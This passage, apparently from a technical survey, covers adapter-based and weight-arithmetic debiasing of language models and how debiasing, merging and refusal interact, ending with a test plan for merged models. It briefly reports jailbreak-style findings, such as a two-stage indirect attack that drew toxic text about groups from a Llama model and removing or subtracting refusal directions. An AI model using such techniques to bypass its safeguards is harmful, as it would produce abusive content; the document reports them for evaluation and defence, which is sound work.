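Lauscher and colleagues studied what they call fairness forgetting, in which large-scale training on a task undoes earlier debiasing. They tested for it by asking models whether a sentence such as "A woman bought a car" implies or contradicts "A physician bought a car". The right answer is neither, so a model that often chooses one or the other is relying on a link between gender and occupation. They report that a task adapter stacked on top of the debiasing adapter preserved fairness even after large-scale training. However, removing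 the debiasing adapter later gives the task adapter inputs unlike those it was trained on.

Stacking two separately trained adapters is less reliable. Holtermann and colleagues combined debiasing adapters with an argumentation adapter trained on online debates. They measured bias against Muslims by comparing the probabilities BERT gave to 465 stereotyped statements about Muslims with those it gave to the same statements about Christians. The difference was no longer statistically significant in three of four setups when the debiasing adapter came first, directly after BERT's own layer, but in only one when the argumentation adapter came first. They attribute this to both adapters having learned to work on the output of BERT's own layers, which only the first adapter in the stack receives.

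They also compared stacking with a learned fusion layer for rating the quality of arguments. On three types of text, correlations with human ratings were 0.672, 0.487 and 0.569 for fusion with BERT, compared with 0.663, 0.465 and 0.560 for a task adapter alone. Fusion did slightly worse on a fourth dataset. This comparison covered only task performance, so it doesn't show whether fusion preserved the debiasing.

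### How DAM works

Kumar, Lesota and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion*, proposed a way of training the adapters independently and combining them afterwards. Their method, DAM, has four steps:

1. Train the task adapter and a task classifier by minimising the task loss L_t, the cross-entropy of the task labels.
2. Train one debiasing adapter per protected attribute against its own adversary. This step uses only the adversary's loss L_bᵢ and ignores the task.
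3. Freeze all the adapters. The base model has been frozen throughout.
4. Train an attention layer that weights the adapters' outputs.

If v_t is the task adapter's output and v₁ to v_k are the debiasing adapters' outputs, the combined output is in essence

v = a_t v_t + a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k

The weights a are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the input. The loss for the last step is

L_fusion = L_t + Σ L_bᵢ

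The adversaries' losses have a plus sign, even though the aim is to make the adversaries fail, because gradient reversal changes the sign for the fusion layer. The fusion layer in effect minimises L_t − Σ γᵢL_bᵢ, while the adversaries still minimise their own losses. Kumar and colleagues set every γ to 1.

The second step would be useless without the others. An adapter that turned every text into the same vector would defeat the adversary perfectly, but that vector would contain no information about the task. The fusion layer has to recover the task information from the task adapter without also recovering the protected attribute.

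### What DAM removed and what it left

Kumar and colleagues first tested DAM with one protected attribute at a time. One dataset had about 430,000 biographies without names or pronouns, and the task was to predict each person's occupation from a list of 28. The other had about 62,000 tweets to classify as normal, spam, abusive or hateful. After training, they froze each model and trained five new classifiers, called attackers, to recover the protected attribute from the model's vectors. They reported the best attacker's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each group, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

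| BERT-Base model | Occupation accuracy | Gender attacker | Hate speech accuracy | Dialect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.07 | 67.15 | 84.83 | 95.87 |
| Full fine-tuning with adversary | 84.21 | 58.35 | 84.15 | 72.95 |
| Task adapter alone | 84.84 | 67.80 | 82.25 | 95.89 |
| One adapter for task and debiasing | 84.40 | 60.94 | 83.30 | 77.97 |
| DAM | 84.86 | 58.93 | 84.76 | 73.54 |

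DAM matched the task accuracy of full fine-tuning and removed about as much information as full fine-tuning with an adversary. It did better on both measures than a single adapter trained for both purposes.

The attacker could still predict the dialect label of 73.54% of tweets from the debiased vectors, compared with 50% by guessing. DAM removed about half of the attacker's advantage over guessing, which fell from 45.9 points to 23.5 on the tweets and from 17.2 to 8.9 on the biographies. A stronger attacker might recover more, so 23.5 and 8.9 points are minimum estimates of what remains.

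Some leakage may be unavoidable. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, a vector that reveals the occupation also reveals something about gender. The race labels are also limited because they came from software that classified each tweet's dialect as African American or White American, not from the tweets' writers. The attacker's score doesn't show whether the classifier treats the two groups equally, so a developer of a hate speech filter should also check how often it wrongly flags harmless tweets in each dialect.

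It is unclear how much the debiasing adapters contributed. Kumar and colleagues found that the attention weights were close to 1 for the task adapter and only slightly above 0 for the debiasing adapters, so the fusion layer may have removed much of the bias itself. DAM had 24.8 million trainable weights on BERT-Base, which is consistent with a fusion layer with three 768 × 768 matrices in each of 12 layers (21.2 million) plus the classifiers. A layer of that size can transform the task adapter's output as well as weight it. This would also explain why DAM beat the task adapter alone by 2.5 points on hate speech, although it used the same task adapter.

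A useful control would train the fusion layer with the same losses but with random adapters in place of the debiasing ones. Random weights worked about as well as real adapters in the merges by Liu and colleagues. If the same happened here, developers could skip the second step of DAM.

### Two attributes at once

Training a model to hide one attribute could make it forget how to hide another. Kumar and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 tweets. The task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the protected attributes were the writer's gender and age. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy for gender and 20% for age, which was split into five groups.

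| BERT-Base model | Attribute removed | Task accuracy | Gender attacker | Age attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None | 92.17 | 71.10 | 42.29 |
| | Gender | 92.80 | 53.80 | 26.92 |
| | Age | 93.79 | 56.26 | 21.89 |
| | Both | 92.39 | 51.96 | 27.43 |
| One adapter for task and debiasing | Both | 89.91 | 52.92 | 21.79 |
| DAM | Gender | 92.32 | 52.75 | 28.12 |
| | Age | 92.06 | 59.18 | 21.24 |
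| | Both | 92.44 | 51.58 | 21.95 |

Full fine-tuning removed age less effectively when it also removed gender, and the age attacker's accuracy rose from 21.89% to 27.43%. The second figure had a standard deviation of 5.4 points across three runs, so a single bad run might explain it. The evidence is clearer on BERT-Mini, a much smaller model, where removing both attributes instead of each alone raised the gender attacker's accuracy from 54.60% to 59.13% and the age attacker's from 22.29% to 24.93%. DAM showed no such loss on either model.

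The case for separate debiasing adapters is weaker. On BERT-Base, a single adapter trained for both the task and debiasing hid gender and age about as well as DAM, although its task accuracy was 2.5 points lower. On BERT-Mini it hid them less well. Attackers predicted gender with 56.99% accuracy and age with 26.72%, compared with 53.28% and 21.91% for DAM.

Removing one attribute also partly removed the other. When DAM targeted only gender, the age attacker's accuracy was 28.12%, compared with 42.93% for the task adapter alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that gender and age may be correlated in the data.

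The experiment was easier than combining two finished debiasing adapters would be, because the fusion layer trained against both adversaries at once. A developer who adds a third attribute later has to train a new fusion layer on task data labelled with all three attributes.

### MAFIA: several kinds of bias without attribute labels

In *MAFIA*, Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used counterfactual adapters instead of adversaries, so they did not need labelled task data. They trained one debiasing adapter each for gender, race, religion and profession, then froze all four. They combined the adapters' outputs with a fusion layer and added a new task adapter on top. They trained the fusion layer and the task adapter only on the task loss, which did not penalise bias.

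To get more varied word pairs, they collected terms from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model suggest a counterpart for each. They then removed rare words. This gave 68 pairs for gender, 156 for race and 86 for religion, compared with 57, 7 and 6 in earlier work. The filter was fairly loose, since the published race list includes "knife" and "spoon". Anyone who generates pairs this way should read them before training.

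The task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 5. To measure bias, Jain and colleagues compared a neutral sentence with versions that named different groups. For example, "A child is playing on the ground" should be equally similar to the sentence about an Indian kid and the one about an African-American kid. If the model gives k groups the scores s₁ to s_k, the gap is the average difference over all pairs of groups:

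Δ = Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ| ÷ [k(k − 1)/2]

The table gives some of the results for BERT. Task performance is the correlation with human ratings.

| Debiasing adapters | Task correlation | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Race | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| One adapter for all four biases | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
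| Gender and race, fused | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| All four, fused (MAFIA) | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Fusing all four adapters reduced every gap and improved the task score. The individual adapters reduced some gaps partly by making the model worse at distinguishing similar sentence pairs from dissimilar ones. A model that gave every pair the same score would have a gap of zero but would be useless for the task. With the race adapter, BERT scored two nearly identical sentences about a flight from New York to Los Angeles at only 2.51, compared with 4.09 without it.

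Fusing only some of the adapters often made bias worse. The gender and race adapters each halved the gender gap when used alone, but fusing them raised it from 0.18 to 0.28. In 6 of the 11 possible combinations of two or more adapters, the gender gap was larger than with no debiasing adapter. This is probably because the fusion layer learned only to predict similarity, so it could use information about gender whenever that helped. On multilingual BERT, fusing just the gender and profession adapters gave the best overall result. The best combination therefore depends on the model, and a developer should measure every kind of bias again after adding or removing an adapter.

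Jain and colleagues summarise performance and bias in one number, useful fairness, which is the task correlation multiplied by 1 − Δ. This number can rise even when bias increases greatly. On XLM-R, another multilingual encoder, MAFIA raised useful fairness from 0.18 to 0.57 because the task correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.72, even though the gender gap grew from 0.11 to 0.46.

Their tests in other languages used this combined measure, so the results are hard to interpret. Although the debiasing data was in English, useful fairness generally improved in French, Hindi, Tamil, Marathi and Gujarati. In Swahili it rose on XLM-R but fell from 0.49 to 0.26 on multilingual BERT. The score alone doesn't show whether the Swahili model became more biased or worse at the task.

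### Open-DeBias: biases absent from the training data

Rani, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested in *Open-DeBias* whether debiasing adapters help with kinds of bias they were not trained on. They started with encoders that had learned to answer multiple-choice reading questions. They trained five adapters on 500 BBQ questions each, covering age, disability, gender, religion and socioeconomic status, and then trained a fusion layer on all 2,500 questions with the rest of the model frozen.

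For ambiguous questions, where the right answer is "unknown", the loss is

L = L_CE + λL_KL

L_CE is the cross-entropy of the correct answer. L_KL measures how far the model's relative preference between the other answers is from an even split. If the model prefers "the girl" to "the boy" by 0.8 to 0.2, L_KL is about 0.22, and an even split gives zero. For disambiguated questions λ is zero, because the text supports one answer. The paper gives λ as 0.1 in the main text and 0.5 in the appendix, so it makes sense to try both when reproducing the method.

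The table gives percent accuracy for the four categories absent from training. BMBI is an earlier debiasing method, and both methods used the DeBERTa-V3-Large encoder.

| Category | Ambiguous: BMBI | Ambiguous: Open-DeBias | Disambiguated: BMBI | Disambiguated: Open-DeBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 45 | 96 | 92 | 99 |
| Physical appearance | 49 | 95 | 89 | 91 |
| Race | 37 | 95 | 93 | 97 |
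| Sexual orientation | 59 | 100 | 97 | 99 |

The high scores on disambiguated questions show that the model hadn't simply learned to answer "unknown" every time. RoBERTa-Large scored 82 to 100% on ambiguous questions but only 64 to 81% on disambiguated ones, so it may have answered "unknown" too often.

A single adapter performed much worse than the five fused ones, scoring 45% on ambiguous questions about race. This is good evidence for fusion only if the single adapter was trained on the same 2,500 questions. Fusing three adapters instead of five made little difference.

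The method also worked in Korean without any Korean training data. With XLM-R, accuracy ranged from 62 to 100% on ambiguous questions and from 68 to 92% on disambiguated ones.

The success on new categories probably reflects a general reading skill more than the removal of particular stereotypes. The right answer to every ambiguous BBQ question is some form of "unknown", whatever group it concerns, so the adapters can learn to choose a specific answer only when the text supports it. Rani and colleagues' own test set also supports this explanation. It has 473,602 questions based on photo captions, and some concern the weather or the time of a meal. Adapters trained on five of its categories raised accuracy on unseen cultural questions from 37% to 87%. This skill helps a model answer questions about a text, but it offers little protection against bias when the model ranks job applicants and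 cannot answer "unknown".

### Switching debiasing on and off

Developers may want debiasing for only some requests. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a search engine, which should ignore gender for "how to become CEO?" but may need it for "earliest pregnancy symptoms". With DAM, developers can restore the original task model by bypassing the debiasing adapters and the fusion layer. They should keep a copy of the task classifier from the first step, because the classifier trained with the fusion layer may not suit the output of the task adapter alone.

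Switching off mitigation for one attribute out of several is harder, because the fusion layer learns to weight a fixed set of adapters. Kumar and colleagues trained a separate version of DAM for gender, for age and for both. Four attributes would have 15 combinations, each with a fusion layer of about 21 million weights on BERT-Base. In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues propose a separate, sparse set of weight changes for each attribute, so that users can apply only the ones they want.

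A switch that turns debiasing on or off also needs a rule for when to use it, and that rule can fail in the same way as the gate on a safety adapter. A developer should measure bias on the requests that the model handles with debiasing off.

### Models that write text

These results apply only partly to models that generate text. DAM removes an attribute from one vector, which a classifier then uses to choose from a short list of labels. A generating model computes new vectors for every token, and it needs some information about gender to keep its pronouns consistent. Removing that information from every vector could damage the writing. MAFIA's gender adapter shows this risk even in an encoder. With the adapter, BERT preferred a meaningful word to a meaningless one in 70% of cases on a fill-in-the-blank test, down from 84% without it.

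Open-DeBias had a much smaller effect outside multiple-choice questions. On StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped continuations, it lowered RoBERTa's score only from 56 to 55, where 50 means no preference. It did better on CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. There the average distance from 50 fell from 17.6 to 9.8. Neither test examines text the model generates.

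The closest evidence on combining a debiasing adapter with another adapter in a text-generating model comes from Holtermann and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, an early model of this kind. As with BERT, stacking the debiasing adapter first reduced bias more. But they measured the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to existing sentences and didn't examine the text it generated.

More recent work suggests that a fixed debiasing adapter may not be enough for generated text. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, report that debiased language models handle familiar prompts well but often fail on unfamiliar ones that strongly invite bias. A test set of familiar prompts would miss these failures. Their method scores each prompt for bias risk and, if the score passes a threshold, updates a LoRA adapter while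 the model is in use. It reduced bias and toxicity in stories and produced more fluent writing than the methods they compared it with.

Current generating models usually have LoRA adapters, for which AdapterHub lists no fusion layer. Developers can instead use weight arithmetic, such as subtracting a bias vector, or borrow the idea behind Lauscher and colleagues' stack. They would train the debiasing adapter first, then freeze it and keep it active while training the task adapter:

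h′ = (W₀ + ΔW_debias + ΔW_task)h

Only ΔW_task changes during the second stage, so the task adapter learns with the debiasing adapter already in place. Training may still undo the debiasing, because the task loss can reward biased predictions. None of these experiments tested this arrangement on a text-generating model, so the developer would need to compare bias in the model's written answers before and after the second stage.

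## Reducing social bias by adding and subtracting weights

DAM reduces bias by training a fusion layer, but a developer can instead do arithmetic on the model's weights. The developer makes a copy of the model more biased, measures how its weights changed, and shifts the original model's weights in the opposite direction. This method needs no labels for protected attributes and works with LoRA and with models that generate text.

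### Making and subtracting a bias vector

The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on stereotyped sentences. The bias vector is the difference between the copy and the original, τ_bias = θ_bias − θ, and the debiased model is

θ_debiased = θ − ατ_bias

where α sets the strength. Ilharco and colleagues introduced this kind of subtraction and found that it weakened the targeted behaviour with little effect on other tasks. *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) applied it to social bias, which it describes as harder to remove than toxicity, the usual target until then.

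With LoRA, the developer subtracts the biased adapter by merging it with a coefficient of −α, much as RESTA subtracts an unsafe adapter. Adding a task adapter with coefficient λ gives the weights W₀ + λΔW_task − αΔW_bias.

Some researchers describe the same step as a merge of two models. They define an inverted model, 2θ − θ_bias, which lies as far from the original as the biased copy does but on the opposite side. Averaging it with the original gives

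(1 − α)θ + α(2θ − θ_bias) = θ − α(θ_bias − θ) = θ − ατ_bias

Suppose biased training raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.2. The inverted weight is 0.8, and with α = 0.3 the merged weight is 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. Subtracting 0.3 × 0.2 from 1.0 gives the same number.

The equality no longer holds if the developer rescales the inverted model to the length of the original. For example, if a model has two weights, (1, 1), and biased training changes only the first, to 1.2, the inverted weights are (0.8, 1), or about (0.88, 1.10) after rescaling. The merge then gives about (0.965, 1.03) instead of (0.94, 1). Rescaling weakens the intended change and shifts a weight that the biased training did not change. In a real model the effect should be much smaller, because the bias vector is usually short compared with the weights.

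As with safety vectors, a value of α that works for one bias vector may not work for another. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) cites evidence that a task vector's length grows almost in proportion to the amount of training data.

### Seven merge rules compared

Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025), in *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*, tested the method on 13 pretrained models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, the largest with 8 billion weights. To make the biased copies, they took StereoSet sentences about race, profession, gender and religion, each with one word missing, and filled every gap with the stereotyped word. They trained whole models, not adapters, on the completed sentences. They then rescaled each inverted model and merged it with the original, using values of α from 0.1 to 0.5.

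Three of the seven merging rules, linear averaging, SLERP and TIES, are also common in safety merges. The Karcher mean finds a central point between models on a curved surface, and NuSLERP is a version of SLERP that rescales each layer separately. DELLA randomly deletes weight changes, small ones more often than large ones, and enlarges the rest. Nearswap moves a weight further towards the second model when the two models' values are close.

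They measured bias with BBQ and two tests of generated text, BOLD and HONEST. BOLD has 23,679 prompts about 43 groups, and a classifier rates how positive or negative the model's text about each group is. HONEST has 420 prompts about people's identities and counts how many of the model's 20 most likely completions contain an offensive word.

Linear averaging and SLERP reduced bias modestly on all three tests. Nearswap usually reduced it further, except for the Qwen models on HONEST. The Karcher mean, NuSLERP and TIES sometimes overcorrected, leaving the models biased towards anti-stereotyped answers. The paper's text mentions BBQ scores of −1.0, the lowest possible, but its charts of individual models go no lower than about −0.25.

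The bias results appear only in charts, but there are numbers for the loss in ability. The table gives average scores across the models, in percent, on four of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. BoolQ and ReCoRD test reading comprehension, CB tests whether one statement follows from another, and COPA tests reasoning about causes and effects. The last column averages all eight tasks.

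| Rule and α | BoolQ | CB | COPA | ReCoRD | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | 68.3 | 50.1 | 78.6 | 85.4 | 61.3 |
| Linear, 0.1 | 68.8 | 49.5 | 77.7 | 85.4 | 60.8 |
| Linear, 0.5 | 68.3 | 47.7 | 74.8 | 82.3 | 60.0 |
| SLERP, 0.1 | 68.6 | 49.7 | 76.6 | 84.8 | 60.8 |
| SLERP, 0.5 | 65.6 | 42.6 | 66.0 | 75.5 | 56.6 |
| Nearswap, 0.1 or 0.5 | 66.6 | 44.6 | 71.3 | 78.8 | 58.5 |
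| NuSLERP, 0.5 | 50.7 | 35.2 | 62.5 | 53.2 | 50.7 |
| Karcher mean, 0.1 or 0.5 | 51.1 | 38.2 | 59.2 | 25.2 | 46.8 |
| DELLA, 0.5 | 56.5 | 27.9 | 57.3 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| TIES, 0.1 or 0.5 | 51.1 | 33.1 | 57.0 | 21.4 | 45.6 |

Stronger debiasing generally reduced reading comprehension and reasoning more. Scores on MultiRC, WiC and WSC, three of the tasks left out of the table, barely changed under any rule, but the pretrained models scored only about 50% on them, so the scores had little room to fall.

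Shirafuji and colleagues recommend SLERP with α between 0.2 and 0.3 as the best balance. Their reasons are unclear, because they say in their discussion that SLERP in this range reduces bias less than linear averaging, but say in their conclusion that it reduces bias more.

The poor results of the other rules may be due more to software settings than to the rules themselves. TIES scored exactly the same at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, so α apparently had no effect. A plausible explanation is that the software divides by the sum of the coefficients. With only one update to merge, α ÷ α is 1, so TIES would subtract the whole bias vector every time. The Karcher mean's result is even odder. For two weight vectors of equal length, the Karcher mean is the midpoint of the arc between them, the same point SLERP gives at α = 0.5, yet SLERP scored 75.5% on ReCoRD and the Karcher mean scored 25.2%.

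Llama-2-7B's BBQ score stayed at about 0.23 and its SuperGLUE score at about 63% under all seven rules, including those that ruined other models. Shirafuji and colleagues suggest that the architecture is responsible. A bias vector close to zero would explain this at least as well, and a developer can check for that by measuring the vector's length.

A preliminary test measured the effect of higher strengths on the smallest GPT-2 model. It used CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, and GLUE, the wider benchmark that includes it.

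| α | CoLA | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.449 | 0.760 |
| 0.2 | 0.440 | 0.759 |
| 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.754 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.669 |

At α = 1 the model had lost almost all of its score on CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement, but its GLUE average had fallen by less than six points. The GPT models showed almost no bias on HONEST at α of about 5, but at that strength the model tested on GLUE could no longer judge grammar at all. Some of the drop in measured bias may come from damage to the GPT models' ability to write coherently, since HONEST counts offensive words and incoherent text contains few of them.

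Linear subtraction with α = 0.1 or 0.2 is a better starting point than SLERP for someone working with adapters. Ordinary LoRA software can do it by changing one coefficient. SLERP also rescales the base weights, so its result can't be stored in a LoRA file.

All 13 models were pretrained versions without safety training. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tested instruction-tuned models, which are closer to the ones people deploy. It both trained these models with its debiasing method and transferred debiasing weights to them. After the training, bias in question answering fell and task performance stayed close to the original.

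*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one kind of bias can increase another, so developers need to measure every kind again after adding or subtracting weights.

### Averaging models with different biases

Plain averaging can also reduce bias if the models are biased in different ways. *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023) showed this with two BERT classifiers trained on tweets. In one training set, men wrote 80% of the tweets labelled positive and women wrote 80% of those labelled negative. In the other, the same imbalance held between younger and older writers.

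They measured bias by demographic parity, the difference in how often the classifier gives each label to the two groups, summed over the labels. With two labels, a score of 0.185 means that one group gets the positive label about 9 percentage points more often.

| Model | Age bias | Accuracy | Gender bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 0.185 | 87.7 | 0.122 | 87.2 |
| Average of the two classifiers | 0.063 | 87.1 | 0.047 | 86.7 |
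| One model trained on both datasets | 0.099 | 89.4 | 0.033 | 89.4 |

Zaman and colleagues measured age and gender bias on different merges, giving the age-biased model 30% of the weight for the age test and 40% for the gender test. If averaging only diluted each bias, the age score would be about 0.3 × 0.185 = 0.056, close to the actual 0.063. The gender score would be 0.6 × 0.122 = 0.073, and the merged model's gender bias was somewhat lower than that. Training one model on both datasets gave higher accuracy and less gender bias than merging, but it requires access to all the data.

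Averaging models doesn't remove what they have in common. Zaman and colleagues trained three GPT-2 models on 3,000 news articles each, including 1,000 that all three shared. On their memorisation scale, the original model scores 1.00 and lower scores mean more memorised text. Each trained model scored 0.22 on its own articles. The averaged model scored about 0.66 on articles used to train only one model, but 0.24 on the shared ones.

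Two adapters for the same base model both inherit its stereotypes, so averaging the adapters will probably leave those stereotypes in place. Averaging may remove a bias that came from only one adapter's training data, just as it can dilute the effect of a single safety adapter.

### Subtracting an adapter that recognises gender

In *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) studied a setting where a developer has task data but is not allowed to see anyone's gender. A compliance officer has the gender labels, and the two can exchange only LoRA adapters. The experiments used an image classifier and photographs of faces, so they are indirect evidence about language models.

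They compared an ordinary task adapter with three alternatives. In the first, the officer trains an adapter to recognise gender, and the developer subtracts it from the base model before training the task adapter. The adversarial variant trains a task adapter and a gender adapter in turn, with gradient reversal on the gender side, and keeps both. The orthogonality variant uses the gender adapter only during training, to discourage the task adapter from resembling it. Of the three, only subtraction and adversarial training merge two adapters in the final model.

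In the table's two tasks, the model judges whether a person is over 40 and whether a person is bald. The parity gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model answers "over 40". Precision is the share of "bald" answers that are correct, and the detection gap is the difference between the shares of bald men and bald women that the model correctly labels as bald. All values are percentages or percentage points.

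| Variant | Adapters in the final model | Age accuracy | Age parity gap | Bald precision | Bald detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task | 89.7 | 20.4 | 57.5 | 43.3 |
| Subtraction | Task minus gender | 89.1 | 20.9 | 56.9 | 42.9 |
| Adversarial | Task plus gender | 87.2 | 18.1 | 30.4 | 2.5 |
| Orthogonality | Task | 89.9 | 20.7 | 60.5 | 1.7 |

Subtracting the gender adapter did almost nothing to reduce bias, possibly because the adapter only sharpens features that the base model already has, so the task adapter can still use them after the subtraction. Adversarial training closed the detection gap, but most of the resulting model's "bald" answers were wrong.

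The orthogonality variant did best on baldness and made almost no difference on age. The baldness result probably depends on very few photographs, because bald women are rare. The loss as printed penalises ‖AᵀA_gender − I‖² and a corresponding term for B, so it is smallest when the two adapters' directions match. An orthogonality penalty would leave out the I, so the loss is worth checking before reproducing the method.

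### What debiasing does to refusal

No published experiment appears to have merged a bias vector or debiasing adapter into a safety-trained model and then measured both bias and refusal. Shirafuji and colleagues used models without safety training, and the face and tweet classifiers cannot refuse requests. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* merges in a safety adapter instead, but for those merges it reports attack success and truthfulness, not bias.

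The closest evidence comes from steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs but not its weights. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to reduce bias, closing less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score. The steering unpredictably changed how often two of the models made things up. They also retested refusal, but report those changes only in charts. Removing refusal instead made Llama-3.1-8B much more likely to agree with toxic statements about groups but hardly affected Qwen-2.5-7B.

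An earlier experiment suggests why bias and refusal might be linked. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) added a bias direction to the model's activations, which was expected to produce more stereotypes. Instead, the model refused to complete harmless sentences such as "The Christian man worked as a". It produced more stereotypes only when the experimenters also subtracted a refusal direction.

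If the same holds for weights, it matters which model the bias vector is made from. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on stereotyped text teaches it stereotypes and also teaches it to stop refusing to write such text. Subtracting that vector would reverse both effects, which might strengthen refusal or cause over-refusal. A vector made from the pretrained version would not include the loss of refusal, though subtracting it could still disturb refusal as a side effect. Nobody appears to have compared the two.

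### Why a low bias score says little about refusal

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) measured safety and bias in the same models. The table gives the results before any fine-tuning. Safety is the percentage of safe responses to HEx-PHI, and the other columns come from the ambiguous questions in a shortened version of BBQ.

| Model | Safe responses | Accuracy | Bias score |
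|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.9 | 57 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-7B | 92.1 | 28 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.9 | 95 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.2 | 66 | 0.11 |

Mistral had better bias scores than Llama, but it gave unsafe responses to 45% of the harmful requests, compared with 6% for Llama. Mistral also responded unsafely to 26 of the 30 requests about malware.

Taraghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations with LoRA and three other methods that train few weights. Across 235 fine-tuned versions, changes in the ambiguous bias score did not correlate significantly with changes in safety. Gemma tended to become more biased as it became safer, while Mistral tended to become less biased. None of these models was made by merging, but there is no obvious reason why merging would make the two scores correlate.

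The two tests use different kinds of requests. BBQ's questions are harmless, and a model can answer "unknown" to every ambiguous one and still write malware on request. There is little reason to expect a bias vector trained on sentences about gender and race to make the model refuse such requests.

Refusals can also make a model look less biased than it is. In a decision-making test in *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), safety-trained models refused 16.1% of the prompts on average, but chose the stereotyped option in 98% of their answers. An unbiased model would choose it half the time. *Silenced Biases* (2025) exposes such biases by suppressing refusal inside the model. After merging in a safety adapter, a developer should therefore calculate bias only from the prompts the model answered and also report the refusal rate.

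Some data presented as safety training data may make bias worse. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that training on human preferences raised models' agreement with stereotypes from under 40% to over 80%, perhaps because it taught them to agree with users. Similar data can also weaken refusal. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, a safety adapter trained mostly on helpful answers made the well-aligned Gemma-2-2B more compliant, raising its attack success rate from 1.5% to 24.5%.

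*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates for harmful requests depend on which group the request targets. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, a two-stage indirect attack succeeded in about 90% of 500 attempts to produce toxic text about groups that the model had protected by refusing direct requests. An average attack success rate or a good BBQ score would hide the differences in refusal rates between groups.

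## Testing whether the safeguards survived

Even if a developer checks every adapter, chooses a sensible merge rule and repairs the result, the merged model may be less safe than expected, so the last step is to test it against its parts. General guidance offers little help with this. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluations, covers neither refusal testing nor red-teaming, in which testers try to break a model's safeguards.

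### A test plan

The plan covers the base model, the base model with each adapter alone, and the exact combination that users will get.

| Test | Base model | Each adapter alone | Final combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, fixed list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful requests, adaptive | Yes | If it weakened refusal | Yes |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Yes |
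| Task skill | Every skill | Its own skill | Every skill |

The exact combination means the final coefficients, the number format, and any gate or switching rule. A developer who tests separately loaded adapters but deploys a merged, rounded copy has tested a different model from the one in use.

All the models should get the same requests, the same system prompt and the sampling settings that users will have. Fraser and colleagues compared a temperature of 0, at which a model always picks the most likely next token, with 0.7, which allows some randomness. Their fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more harmful requests on average at 0.7, while temperature made no clear difference for Mistral. Randomness also means that a user who repeats a request may get a different answer. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 5% of the time, the probability of at least one harmful answer in ten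 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Testing each request several times gives a better estimate of this risk than testing it once.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) names two tests for over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, which both use harmless prompts with risky-sounding words. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts to contrast with its 250 safe ones, so it can expose a model that reacts only to alarming words. BBQ is a reasonable first test for bias, but a model that will rank job applications also needs a test with job applications.

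The developer then calculates retention for each adapter and reports the lowest value beside the average. Tang and colleagues expect safety to be what merging usually damages. In their simulated collection of adapters, other adapters damaged safety far more often than the reverse. In Choudhary and colleagues' merges, however, refusal ruined the ability to grade harm, so checking the safety score alone isn't enough.

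### Which combinations to test

Six adapters can be used in 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations, counting each adapter alone. *When Skills Meet Safety* reports that one kind of adaptive test took about three hours of GPU time for 50 requests. Running it on all 63 combinations would take roughly 190 hours, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after changing a coefficient.

Most of that work is unnecessary for a permanent merge, because users will only ever use one of the 63 combinations. The developer needs to test eight models: the base model, the six single adapters and the full merge. If the full merge fails, the developer can test six more merges, each leaving out one adapter, to help find the cause. If refusals return only when the coding adapter is left out, the next candidates to test are the five pairs that include it. The coefficients of the remaining adapters have to stay fixed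 during this search. If the software rescales them to add up to 1, leaving out any other adapter strengthens the safety adapter, so each one will appear to be causing the failure.

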